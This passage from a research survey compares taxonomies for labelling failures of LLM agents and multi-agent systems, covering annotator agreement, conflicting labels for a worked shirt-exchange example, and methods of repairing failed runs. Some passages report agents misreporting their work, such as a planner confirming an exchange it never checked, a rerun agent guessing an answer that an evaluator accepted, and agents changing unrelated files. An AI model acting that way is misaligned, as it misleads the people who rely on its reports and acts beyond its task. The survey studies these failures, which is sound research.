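All the models in that test are now several generations old, but newer ones also struggle with fine labels. The best score on the failure modes in *ATBench* was 16.5%, from a small model with 4 billion parameters trained for this kind of diagnosis in *AgentDoG*. GPT-5.4 scored 13.5%. Human annotators reached 67.3% on their sample, so ambiguous categories explain only part of the models' low scores.

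### Consistent labels can still be wrong

Kappa measures reliability, the extent to which different annotators give the same labels. It doesn't measure validity, whether the labels correctly describe what happened, because annotators who share a misunderstanding will agree with each other.

Luan and colleagues had a fourth annotator review every run together with the three independent annotations, with authority to overrule all three. The reviewer removed the label for violating the task's constraints from 16 runs where all three had given it. The reviewer also added 123 labels that none of the three had given, 86 of them for repeated or stalled progress. All three had submitted identical records for 210 runs, and the reviewer changed the record for 23 of these. In 100 of the 536 runs, the final record matches none of the first three.

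The reviewer was one person who could also make mistakes, so these changes don't prove that the three annotators were wrong. But if the final labels are correct, 11% of the annotators' unanimous first labels were wrong. Kappa can't detect these errors because it counts every unanimous decision as agreement.

The same problem arises when a model checks its own work. In Fan and colleagues' memory study, one model failed 36 questions on a benchmark that placed all the relevant conversations in its input. DeepSeek-V4 labelled 63.9% of these failures as state drift. Two passes by the same model are likely to share the same biases, so the researchers added a judge from another developer, GPT-4o, which labelled 55.6% as drift. Both models chose drift in only 44.4% of cases, and the researchers report that figure, which is almost a third lower than DeepSeek-V4's.

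Two human annotators also labeled 12 failures, chosen to include many that the judges had disputed. The annotators agreed with each other on whether the failure was drift in 10 cases, but one agreed with the judge in only 7 cases and the other in only 5. Both found less drift than the judge did. On five of the failures, they independently chose the same alternative label. Some of these were answers that gave a person's name where the question called for a date. The judge had labeled them drift, but both annotators labeled them answers of the wrong kind. The sample is too small and too difficult to give an error rate, but it suggests that the judge's mistakes had a pattern, which further passes by the same model would probably have repeated.

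A shared convention can also produce high agreement on labels that are wrong. If two annotators always labeled the point where an agent gave up as the critical step, they would agree almost perfectly, even if the agent had lost its chance of success much earlier.

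## Where the taxonomies contradict one another

Annotators who agree on labels within one taxonomy can still contradict annotators who use another, because the taxonomies divide errors differently. The table labels the shirt exchange under MAST, TRAIL, AgentErrorTaxonomy, AgentRx and the scheme that Li and colleagues built from research papers and GitHub. Each entry is the closest fit, based on the quoted words. The AgentErrorTaxonomy entries are based on the names of its error types. Steps 1, 3 and 4 contain no error, and step 9 only passes on the false belief from step 5.

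| Step | MAST | TRAIL | AgentErrorTaxonomy | AgentRx | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Planner omits the price condition | Information withholding: "failure to share or communicate important data"; or disobeying the task: "specified constraints" | Context handling failure: "forgetting important context" | Memory (over-simplification) or planning (constraint ignorance) | Invention of new information: "omitting relevant information without justification" | Agent, planning stage: constraint modelling failure |
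| 5. Worker notes "same price" | Incorrect verification, a weak fit: "failure to adequately validate" | Tool output misinterpretation: "made assumptions about the tool output" | Reflection (outcome misinterpretation) or memory (hallucination) | Misinterpretation of tool output: reasoning that would "contradict the tool output" | Agent, execution stage: perception or reasoning |
| 6. Call lacks an argument | None | Formatting error: "structuring of output in a specific format" | Action (parameter error) | Invalid invocation: "missing args" | Agent, execution stage: tool misuse ("wrong arguments") |
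| 7. Worker repeats the failed call | None: step repetition needs "previously completed steps" | Resource abuse: "called the tool excessively" | Planning (inefficient planning) | Invalid invocation again | Agent, execution stage: self-regulation ("repeated failed retry") |
| 8. Exchange goes through | Disobeying the task: "specified constraints" | Goal deviation: "deviated from the task" | None | None | None |
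| 10. Planner confirms without checking | No verification: "omission of proper checking" | Task orchestration, a weak fit: "progress monitoring" | Reflection (progress misjudgment) | Adherence failure, if the shop's rules require a check: "skipping steps" | Agent, final answer: self-regulation ("monitoring and recovery") |

The five schemes never all agree on a step, even on its broad group. Four of them have a label for the missing argument at step 6, but TRAIL lists formatting errors under reasoning and AgentErrorTaxonomy lists parameter errors under action. The number of labels also differs. TRAIL gives the run six and MAST up to four, while AgentRx's annotators label every failure but count the run only under the category of the critical failure.

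### The missing price condition

In MAST, the planner's message at step 2 fits two modes. It withholds information, because the planner knew the condition and the worker needed it, and it violates the task specification, because the customer had stated the condition. MAST groups the first mode under misalignment between agents and the second under system design, so the choice of mode determines which group's failure count goes up. An annotator may also record both.

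The same problem occurs in real traces. Cemri and colleagues describe an AppWorld run in which a phone agent didn't tell its supervisor what format a username needed. The supervisor didn't ask, and the logins kept failing. They label this "information withholding", although "fail to ask for clarification" describes the supervisor's part equally well.

The AgentRx label is stranger, because the planner invented nothing, and the checklist question for that category excludes a condition that was in the customer's message. An annotator who follows the checklist has to choose another category. The omission is an adherence failure if some rule or plan required the planner to pass the condition along. It is intent–plan misalignment if the planner misunderstood the customer, which can't be determined from the trace. Barke and colleagues allow only one category per run, so the same omission could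 be counted under any of the three.

The most exact description comes from Shekkizhar and colleagues, whose "scope distortion" covers a delegated task that drops a directive such as a price ceiling. However, they restrict their taxonomy to failures caused by boundaries of information and authority between agents, and the shop's planner and worker serve the same principal.

The label can affect which fix people try. If they call the failure "invention", they may check that every claim in a message has a source, and the planner's message would pass because everything in it was true. The label "withholding" suggests comparing the message with the customer's request, which would reveal what the planner left out.

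### Repeated steps

Repeating a step is the most common mode in MAST's data, and Cemri and colleagues count it as a design issue. Deshpande and colleagues count it as resource abuse, a planning and coordination error. Their definition requires that the agent called the tool too often because of memory problems, a cause that a reader of the trace usually has to guess. They also instruct annotating models to mark the last instance of resource abuse but the first instance of every other error.

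The resource abuse category was hard to apply. When reviewers rechecked 63 TRAIL traces, it accounted for a third of the changes in the SWE-bench traces and about a fifth in the GAIA traces.

When an agent keeps retrying a failed call, Li and colleagues look at how it used the error message. If it ignored the message, they class the loop as a failure of self-regulation, which points to retry limits and better recovery logic as fixes. *Exploring Autonomous Agents* (2025), based on 104 failed runs, puts the same loop under planning because the model doesn't learn from its past errors. Bi and colleagues put it under control flow, which they separate from reasoning and action.

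Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, classify repetition as a planning failure if the agent can't develop another strategy, and as a verification failure if it has a workable plan but doesn't notice that its action had no effect. Step 7 of the shirt exchange is a verification failure under this rule, because the worker finds the missing argument one step later. If the harness had stopped the run at step 7, the trace would have fitted either category.

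### Acting without asking

In MAST, acting on unclear data instead of asking is an agent failure. The AgentRx category for missing information is called "under-specified user intent", which seems to imply that the user is at fault, but one of its questions is whether the agent went ahead without the information or didn't ask for it. The same label therefore covers agents that should have asked and agents that had nobody to ask. This matters for the results because the category is the largest among the *τ-bench* failures.

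TRAIL has no label for failing to ask for clarification. The closest label is incorrect problem identification, which Deshpande and colleagues attribute to ambiguous prompts as well as model confusion. Their search agent could return a request for clarification as its final answer, but their coding agent had no tool for asking questions and was instructed not to give up.

Li and colleagues label a failure "mixed" when the agent and outside conditions, including people, share responsibility, or when the evidence doesn't point to one main source. Their annotators gave this label to only 10 of the 1,196 GitHub records, and attributed 618 to the agent and 568 to outside conditions.

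### Hallucination

MAST has no mode for hallucination. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that hallucination causes some failures, but they concentrated on patterns that better design could reduce. TRAIL has two subtypes, one for unsupported statements and one for invented tool results or abilities. AgentErrorTaxonomy has a single type, listed under memory, and AgentRx has "invention of new information". Dong and colleagues have a planning category for plans that rely on a feature that doesn't exist.

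The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) defines hallucination most broadly, including plans that go wrong because the agent reasons illogically or misjudges its own reasoning. Much of what other taxonomies call planning error would be hallucination under this definition, so a hallucination rate means little unless the definition is given.

### Outages and blocked requests

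MAST has no category for a network outage. Barke and colleagues list four of their categories that MAST lacks: system failure, triggered guardrails, unsupported requests and invalid calls. Other sources differ on how prominent outages are. Failures of external tools and services are the largest type in the GitHub records, but system errors are rare in TRAIL. In three of AgentRx's four groups of runs, system failure was the critical failure in at most 2.6% of cases.

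The schemes that include outside obstacles still classify them differently. If a website refuses a request with a 403 error, the AgentRx checklist treats the refusal as a guardrail. TRAIL lists the same code as an authentication error, alongside rate limits and server faults. Dong and colleagues may not count the run as an agent failure. They audited 150 runs that benchmarks had scored as failures, all by computer-use agents, which operate websites and desktop software. Seven runs had broken tasks, including five from AssistantBench, a set of web research questions. In one, a search for places to eat ran into an error at DuckDuckGo and then a CAPTCHA at Google.

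In AgentRx, that run would probably count as "guardrails triggered", the category that accounts for a fifth of its Magentic-One failures. Someone comparing models should exclude a task that no agent could complete, but a developer whose customers will meet the same CAPTCHA needs to know how often it stops the agent.

### Mapping one scheme onto another

The schemes cannot be translated one-to-one, partly because, as the survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) notes, some sort failures by the agent's functional components and others by the stage of the work. A memory error can occur at any stage, so a table that matches "memory" to one stage will be wrong for many runs.

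Li and colleagues matched their 65 failure types to MAST's 14 modes. Types without a MAST counterpart made up 63% of their GitHub records and 67% of their records from research papers. Failures of external tools alone make up 26.3% of the GitHub records but only 2.8% of those from papers, so outages explain part of the GitHub figure but can't explain the figure for papers. Every MAST mode matched at least one of the 65 types, but MAST makes finer distinctions about how agents work together.

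These percentages are based on the assumption that all records of a given type are alike. To test this, the researchers read 50 GitHub episodes to see whether MAST could express each one. They judged that it could not express 39, compared with 33 according to the table of types. The totals are fairly close, but the two methods agreed on only 36 of the 50 episodes (Cohen's kappa of about 0.32). The mapping gives a rough idea of how much MAST leaves out but is unreliable for any single failure.

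Barke and colleagues found a much smaller gap when they ran their tool, AgentRx, on 1,022 MAST traces. Only 7.6% received a label with no MAST counterpart. This is unsurprising, because the traces came from the kinds of system that MAST describes, whereas the GitHub records include every sort of broken interface. AgentRx also gives each run a single label, so an invalid call that the agent later corrected would not appear. The traces had no reference labels for this task, so nobody knows how many of its labels were right.

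Shekkizhar and colleagues mapped each of their 20 failure modes to MAST and found no equivalent for seven. Even where a mode has an equivalent, the two taxonomies can judge the same behavior differently. In one of their security scenarios, an agent receives a private memo telling it not to name the real culprit, while another agent holds the evidence. The first agent's silence matches MAST's information withholding, but the agent's principal asked for it.

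Dong and colleagues adapted MAST instead of mapping it, because they needed a scheme for single agents. They dropped the categories that only make sense with several agents, and they turned breakdowns in communication into failures to carry information from one step to the next. They gave more weight to clicking the right control and to checking the results of long tasks. The nine resulting categories are:

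- planning: violating the specification, repeating a plan without finding an alternative, and planning around nonexistent features;
- execution: selecting the wrong control, losing earlier information, and misusing a tool or reaching its limits;
- verification: stopping too early, checking wrongly or not at all, and repeating actions that have no effect.

The adaptation restored hallucination and tool errors, which MAST leaves out, but it has no category for failing to ask for clarification, although a single agent can fail to ask its user. The categories were also hard to apply. Two language models labelled all 150 runs and disagreed on the verdict or the category in 74 of them. People then reviewed those 74 and 30 of the runs on which the models had agreed.

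Even a careful mapping can't fix overlapping categories within a taxonomy. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) points out that TRAIL's "goal deviation" and "instruction non-compliance" describe nearly the same thing, although TRAIL classifies one as a planning error and the other as a reasoning error. In one trace, the model skipped its planned search and answered from its own knowledge, and the annotators applied both labels to that single act. Anyone translating TRAIL's counts into another taxonomy would first have to find and merge such pairs.

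### The dispute over the model and the design

When category names suggest causes, a disagreement about categories is also a disagreement about what causes failures. Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better base models won't be enough to remove all of MAST's failures, comparing agent teams to human organisations, which can fail badly even when their members are capable. If they are right, developers should focus on roles, handovers and checks. Deshpande and colleagues, by contrast, call the reasoning of language models a critical source of failure and read the many output errors in TRAIL as a sign that models struggle to understand their tasks. This implies better models would help most.

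The strongest evidence for the design side comes from experiments that keep the model fixed. In ChatDev running GPT-4o, clearer roles raised task success by 9.4% and an added check against the task's overall goal raised it by 15.6%, though many tasks still failed. MetaGPT and ChatDev also differed when both used GPT-4o. MetaGPT had 60–68% fewer design and misalignment failures, but 1.56 times as many verification failures.

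Some later writers claim more than these results support. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, write that multi-agent systems fail in production at rates of 41% to 87%, and that 79% of the failures originate in specification and coordination rather than in the model. The failure rates come from benchmark tests of open-source systems, not from production. The 79% matches the combined share of MAST's first two groups in the April 2025 version, so it is a share of labels rather than of failures. Those labels include disobeying the task, which Cemri and colleagues say can stem from the model.

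Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's other criticism is sound. Most comparisons of agent designs also change how much information each design receives, so a better result may come from more tool calls or longer inputs. They therefore fixed the model (Claude Opus 4.6), the tools and the prompt template, and tested five ways of coordinating agents on 100 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Three of their five predictions about how the designs would differ held in the expected direction, but no difference between two designs stayed statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. With only 100 questions, the test could have missed real effects, and forecasting requires agents to hand over less work than building software does. Still, the study shows that the effect of design is harder to isolate than the ChatDev results suggest.

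On the other side, experiments that change the model and keep the design suggest that the design isn't the only cause of "system design" failures. In MetaGPT, GPT-4o produced 39% fewer of these failures than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the gap between strong and weak open models was larger. In the outage tests by IBM and Berkeley, the strongest model had about half as many failure modes per failed run as the weakest. TRAIL doesn't provide a comparable test because its two sets of traces differ in task, harness and model.

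Some failures persist in strong models. The agents that Shekkizhar and colleagues tested, all running on models from 2026, never rechecked one another's factual claims, and the researchers conclude that the protocol has to include that check. This supports the conjecture in MAST, but models from different companies may also share a habit that training could change. Cemri and colleagues allow for this, arguing that agents withhold information or ignore each other partly because they misjudge what other agents need to know, and that a remedy will probably require both better structure and better models.

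*Aegis* shows why the two explanations are hard to separate. Models got distracted when reading tool results, and the same distraction made them less reliable at applying an airline's or a shop's rules. With GPT-4.1, 75% of airline failures and 88% of shop failures were failures to use information the agent already had. Either shortening the input or using a model that copes better with clutter might prevent the same failure, so showing that one change works doesn't show that the other wouldn't.

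None of these studies reran MAST's seven systems with a model from late 2026, which would test the conjecture most directly. In the shirt exchange, a stronger model might have relayed the price condition and recorded the price correctly. A harness that showed the customer the 5-dollar difference before any irreversible call would have prevented the wrong exchange with either model.

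## Whether labelling failures helps to fix them

A failure label helps with repair if developers or agents who know the label fix the failure more often than those who know only that the run failed. A label could help by grouping runs that the same repair would fix. *ProbeAgent* gives the example of one agent that analyses data but never exports the CSV file, and another that queries a database but never exports the JSON file. Both agents finish the computation but don't deliver its output, so one change might fix both.

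If a repair method gives an agent extra attempts, it has to beat plain repetition to show that labelling failures helps to fix them. Comparing success rates before and after the repair isn't enough, because agents often succeed on another attempt without help. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026), an agent based on Qwen3.6-27B solved 38.8% of 165 GAIA tasks. Counting a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded added 10.9 percentage points.

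### MAST's changes to ChatDev and AG2

Cemri and colleagues tested repairs on two of the systems they had studied. In ChatDev's simulated company, the chief product officer sometimes ended a discussion with the chief executive before they had covered the task's constraints, a failure that MAST labels as disobeying the role specification. The researchers rewrote the prompts so that only the senior agent could end a discussion, and told the agents that check the work to look for edge cases specific to the task. Separately, they let ChatDev repeat its phases, up to a fixed limit, until the chief technology officer confirmed that the agents had dealt with all review comments.

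For AG2, they added a verification section to the prompt. They also tried replacing the original pair of agents with a solver, a coder and a verifier, and only the verifier could end the conversation. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. The AG2 figures are averages of six runs on 200 school maths problems.

| Version | ChatDev, 32 programs | ChatDev, HumanEval | AG2 with GPT-4 | AG2 with GPT-4o |
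|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.0 | 89.6 | 84.75 | 84.25 |
| Rewritten prompts | 34.4 | 90.3 | 89.75 | 89.00 |
| Reorganised agents | 40.6 | 91.5 | 85.50 | 88.83 |

The gains of 9.4% and 15.6% that Cemri and colleagues report for ChatDev are percentage points, equal to 3 and 5 more working programs out of 32, on tasks such as a chess game and a BMI calculator. Even if the reorganisation broke no program that had worked before, five extra successes would give a two-sided p-value of about 0.06. On HumanEval, a set of short coding problems, neither change raised the score by as much as two points.

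The cause of the larger gain is also uncertain. In their main text, Cemri and colleagues attribute it to an added check against the task's overall goal, but in an appendix they attribute it to the loop with the final sign-off. The loop gives ChatDev more rounds of work as well as more checking, so better verification may not explain all of the improvement.

In AG2, reorganising the agents made no significant difference to accuracy with GPT-4 (p = 0.4), while the longer prompt raised it by 5 points. With GPT-4o, both changes helped. The researchers also used their automatic annotator to count MAST's failure modes before and after each change, and concluded that in both systems reorganising the agents reduced failures more than rewriting prompts did. In AG2, though, the version with the longer prompt solved at least as many problems, so a developer who picked the change with the larger drop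 in labelled failures would not have picked the more accurate version.

Nobody tried to improve the same systems without MAST, so these experiments can't show what the labels contributed. Someone who read the ChatDev traces without a taxonomy could also have noticed that the wrong agent was ending discussions.

### Repair against resampling

*AgentDebug* reports a 26% relative gain in task success across ALFWorld, GAIA and WebShop when failed agents receive feedback and try again. For example, an agent that solved 40% of tasks would then solve about 50%. The abstract also reports that the method beat its strongest competitor by 24% on fully correct diagnoses and 17% on finding the right step, but these figures measure diagnosis rather than repair.

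For comparison, the three plain attempts on GAIA raised success by about 28% in relative terms. AgentDebug's 26% gain therefore can't be interpreted without knowing how many extra attempts the agent had and what the same number of plain attempts would have achieved. This doesn't mean that the gain was luck, since the models and tasks differ.

*AgentDebugX*, an open-source debugging toolkit, repaired 13 of 73 failed GAIA tasks with one rerun each, while three self-correction methods repaired 4 to 6. *AgentTether* (2026) compared several kinds of help on 123 retail, airline and banking tasks that an agent using Qwen3.7-max had failed.

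| Help given to the agent | Tasks repaired |
|---|---|
| None, just another attempt | 43.09% |
| The evaluator's verdict | 39.02% |
| Written reflection on the failure | 44.72% |
| Diagnosis based on a graph of the run | 60.16% |
| The same diagnosis, plus intervention during the new run | 69.11% |

Knowing only that the run had failed was slightly worse than having no information, and general reflection hardly helped. The detailed diagnosis gained 17 points. Because it identified the part of the run where the failure arose, the result supports diagnosis in general but not the use of categories in particular. A plain retry repaired 23 of 26 retail failures but only 22 of 83 in banking.

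Luan and colleagues asked whether repair methods correct a failure or just produce a luckier run. They used the 536 failed web runs they had labelled with four categories derived from MAST. All the agents used DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

In their own method, simple rules check each completed step for signs of the four categories, such as a repeated tool call or an answer that follows an unresolved error. A language model then confirms or rejects each suspected failure. When a step's score passes a threshold, the software stops the run and rebuilds it from recorded results up to that step. The agent continues live from there, with an instruction that names the suspected categories and quotes the evidence.

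| Method | Attempts | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Start again without guidance | Up to 3 | 6.90% |
| Start again after reflecting on the failed answer | Up to 3 | 4.29% |
| Start again with general advice from a critic | Up to 3 | 3.73% |
| Resume from the last step | 1 | 1.31% |
| Resume from a random step | 1 | 3.73% |
| Resume from a suspicious step with its label and evidence | 1 | 20.15% |

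The reflective methods did no better than starting again without guidance. Luan and colleagues also reran 54 runs that had succeeded, three times each, and 85 of the 162 reruns failed, so rerunning can turn successes into failures as well as the reverse. It can also produce a correct answer for the wrong reason. In one task, the agent had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. The rerun agent found no weather records and answered 30% from general knowledge, and the evaluator accepted it.

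Across the three systems, the targeted method used 1,328 model calls and the unguided reruns used 1,021, or about 81 repairs per 1,000 calls against 36. But the rerun count looks too low. The reruns left 499 failures unrepaired after three attempts each, so there were at least 1,500 attempts and fewer than one recorded call per attempt. Either the log missed calls or many reruns ended before they reached the model. If many ended early, the reruns' 6.90% repair rate understates what rerunning can achieve. The rerun prompt also asked for "only the final answer" and a note on the evidence needed, which may have discouraged agents from browsing.

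With one attempt each, the targeted method beat resumption from a random step by more than 16 points, so resuming partway through doesn't explain that gain. But the method both chose a better step and gave the agent a label with evidence, and Luan and colleagues didn't test these separately. *CUADebug* (2026), on agents that operate a computer, comes closer to separating them. In most of its tests, the agent restarts one step before the root cause that people had marked, with or without a diagnosis. Without a diagnosis, it completed 13.89% of the tasks. The diagnoses came in different prompt formats, so the researchers warn against attributing differences in results to the quality of the diagnosis alone.

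### A failure list drawn from one system's traces

MAST's labels come from the traces of five systems and may not cover every failure of another system. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, by a Berkeley group that includes several of MAST's authors, presents AdaMAST, which builds a separate list of labels for each system. AdaMAST's three axes are the harness, the agents' roles, and knowledge of the subject. People neither write the labels nor annotate the traces.

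1. Language models read a sample of the system's traces and describe the subject, the agents' roles and recurring signs of trouble, such as loops.
2. They propose codes for each of the three axes. For the harness and the subject, a model first suggests common failures and keeps those that the traces support. Role codes come entirely from the traces, so a system without distinct roles gets none.
3. They merge duplicates and remove codes without evidence. In 203 uses of the program, the median list shrank from 24 codes to 20.
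4. Four model annotators apply the draft to five traces that were held back. The program accepts the list if their average kappa for broad areas of failure is at least 0.75 and the codes meet a minimum for coverage. Otherwise it merges, adds or renames codes and tries again, for up to five rounds.

The resulting codes can be very specific. One code for command-line tasks describes an agent that doesn't notice that the command for managing services fails inside its container. A list drawn from the shop's traces might include "planner drops the customer's condition when assigning work", which identifies the message that needs changing.

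The agreement score of 0.75 is easier to reach than the same score between people working separately, because the model annotators settle which errors occurred before they classify them. The researchers say the score shows that the categories are used consistently, not that the labels are correct. To test correctness, they had four models label 117 TRAIL traces and compared the labels with those of human experts. With the same models and prompts, kappa was 0.516 for TRAIL's own 20 categories and 0.682 for 29 codes drawn from the traces.

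This comparison covers only three broad areas (reasoning, planning and system), and AdaMAST's codes had to be matched to them first. Agreement on the 20 individual categories was about 0.34 even with a more elaborate procedure. The kappa of 0.682 also depends on counting an area as present if any one of the four models reports it. It falls to 0.500 if two models must report it and to 0.307 if three must.

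### How much the tailored list adds

To test the lists, the researchers had working agents pause at set points, check their recent steps against a list of failure modes, and repair any failures they found. The coding tests used SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of 50 tasks. In a separate test, a program repeatedly rewrote the code of an agent system for olympiad maths, guided by a diagnosis of the previous version's failures.

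| Test | No feedback | Free-text reflection | MAST | Tailored list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent with GPT-5, one run of 50 tasks | 50% | 60% | 68% | 70% |
| Claude Code with Haiku 4.5, three runs of 50 tasks | 64.0% | Not tested | 67.3% | 70.7% |
| Redesign for olympiad maths, 655 new problems | 84.6% | 87.9% | 89.5% | 91.9% |

With SWE-agent, all three kinds of feedback used the same pauses, so they differ only in what the agent checked against. The agent solved 4 more tasks with MAST than with free-text reflection, and 1 more with the tailored list than with MAST. Claude Code solved 5 more tasks with the tailored list than with MAST across 150 attempts. Every version cost $24 to $28 per 50 tasks, excluding the one-time cost of building the list. The maths test has the largest sample, but it compares only one redesign of each kind.

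MAST provided most of the improvement in the SWE-agent test, even though it was written for teams of agents and SWE-agent is a single agent. This suggests that a general list may be enough to prompt an agent to check its work. The tailored list did slightly better in all three tests, but its lead of one task in the SWE-agent test could easily be chance.

The lists overlap little. The researchers compared lists for six kinds of task using the Jaccard index, the number of codes two lists share divided by the number of distinct codes in the two lists combined. The mean was 0.14, which for two lists of 20 codes means about five in common. When the researchers grouped the codes into broad families, such as looping or breaking the required format, the mean rose to 0.50.

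A universal taxonomy therefore seems feasible for broad families of failure but not for detailed codes. The small margin over MAST is compatible with this, because the most common fifth of the codes made up 60% to 80% of the recorded failures in the lists the researchers examined. Part of the low overlap may also arise because models can give similar failures different names. Comparing two lists generated from the same traces would show how much.

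Using a list of failure modes from another subject lowered accuracy only slightly. On a set of science questions, redesigns guided by the science list reached 37.8% accuracy, compared with 35.6% using a list from theorem problems and 33.3% using one from competitive programming. The test had only 40 questions, so the largest gap amounts to about two of them.

The number of labels was again a poor guide to success. In one of the Claude Code runs, a judging model found 51 errors without feedback, where the agent solved 30 tasks, 36 with MAST, where it solved 34, and 48 with the tailored list, where it solved 35. It was more useful to look at how often sessions with a particular code failed. The agent ran only some of the tests and reported general success in 61 of the 150 sessions, and 41% of those failed, against 34% of all sessions. It changed unrelated files in only 12 sessions, but 11 of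 them failed. A developer who worked through the codes in order of frequency would reach the unrelated file changes much later, although they were the more damaging error.

### Categories compared with plain descriptions

These comparisons don't establish that agents benefit from the category names themselves, because a tailored list also gives them more information about likely mistakes. The AdaMAST paper tested this on theorem problems by presenting the same diagnosis as codes, as a prose summary or as raw excerpts from the trace. Mean accuracy over three runs was 61.1% with prose and 56.7% with either codes or excerpts, a difference within the variation between runs. The paper concludes that the advantage of codes is that developers can build the list once and reuse it.

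As a control for the pauses, Claude Code was also tested on 133 hard questions about office documents with pauses to check its work but no list. It solved 59 this way and 69 with the tailored list. It solved 20 questions only with the list and 10 only without it (p ≈ 0.10), so the gain could be due to chance.

*Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) makes the most direct comparison of retries with and without a diagnosis, though it studies written reasoning rather than agents. On the same 1,068 wrong answers, a retry that included the type of error corrected 18.5%, and a plain retry corrected 15.1%. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.010) but small. At most 16% of the wrong answers began correctly before the first identifiable error, so a repair had little to preserve in the rest.

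A label might help more if it determined which repair the agent receives. *Diagnosis Before Recovery* (2026) proposes this for agents that don't write code, with separate repairs for invalid actions, faulty procedures and imprecise formats.

Labels can also mislead models. AdaMAST asked models to predict whether a run had succeeded, with the failure list in their input. Accuracy on theorem problems fell by 13 to 24 points when the models had to go through the list code by code first. The models found real errors and predicted failure even when the run had recovered from them. An agent that checks itself this way could undo correct work.
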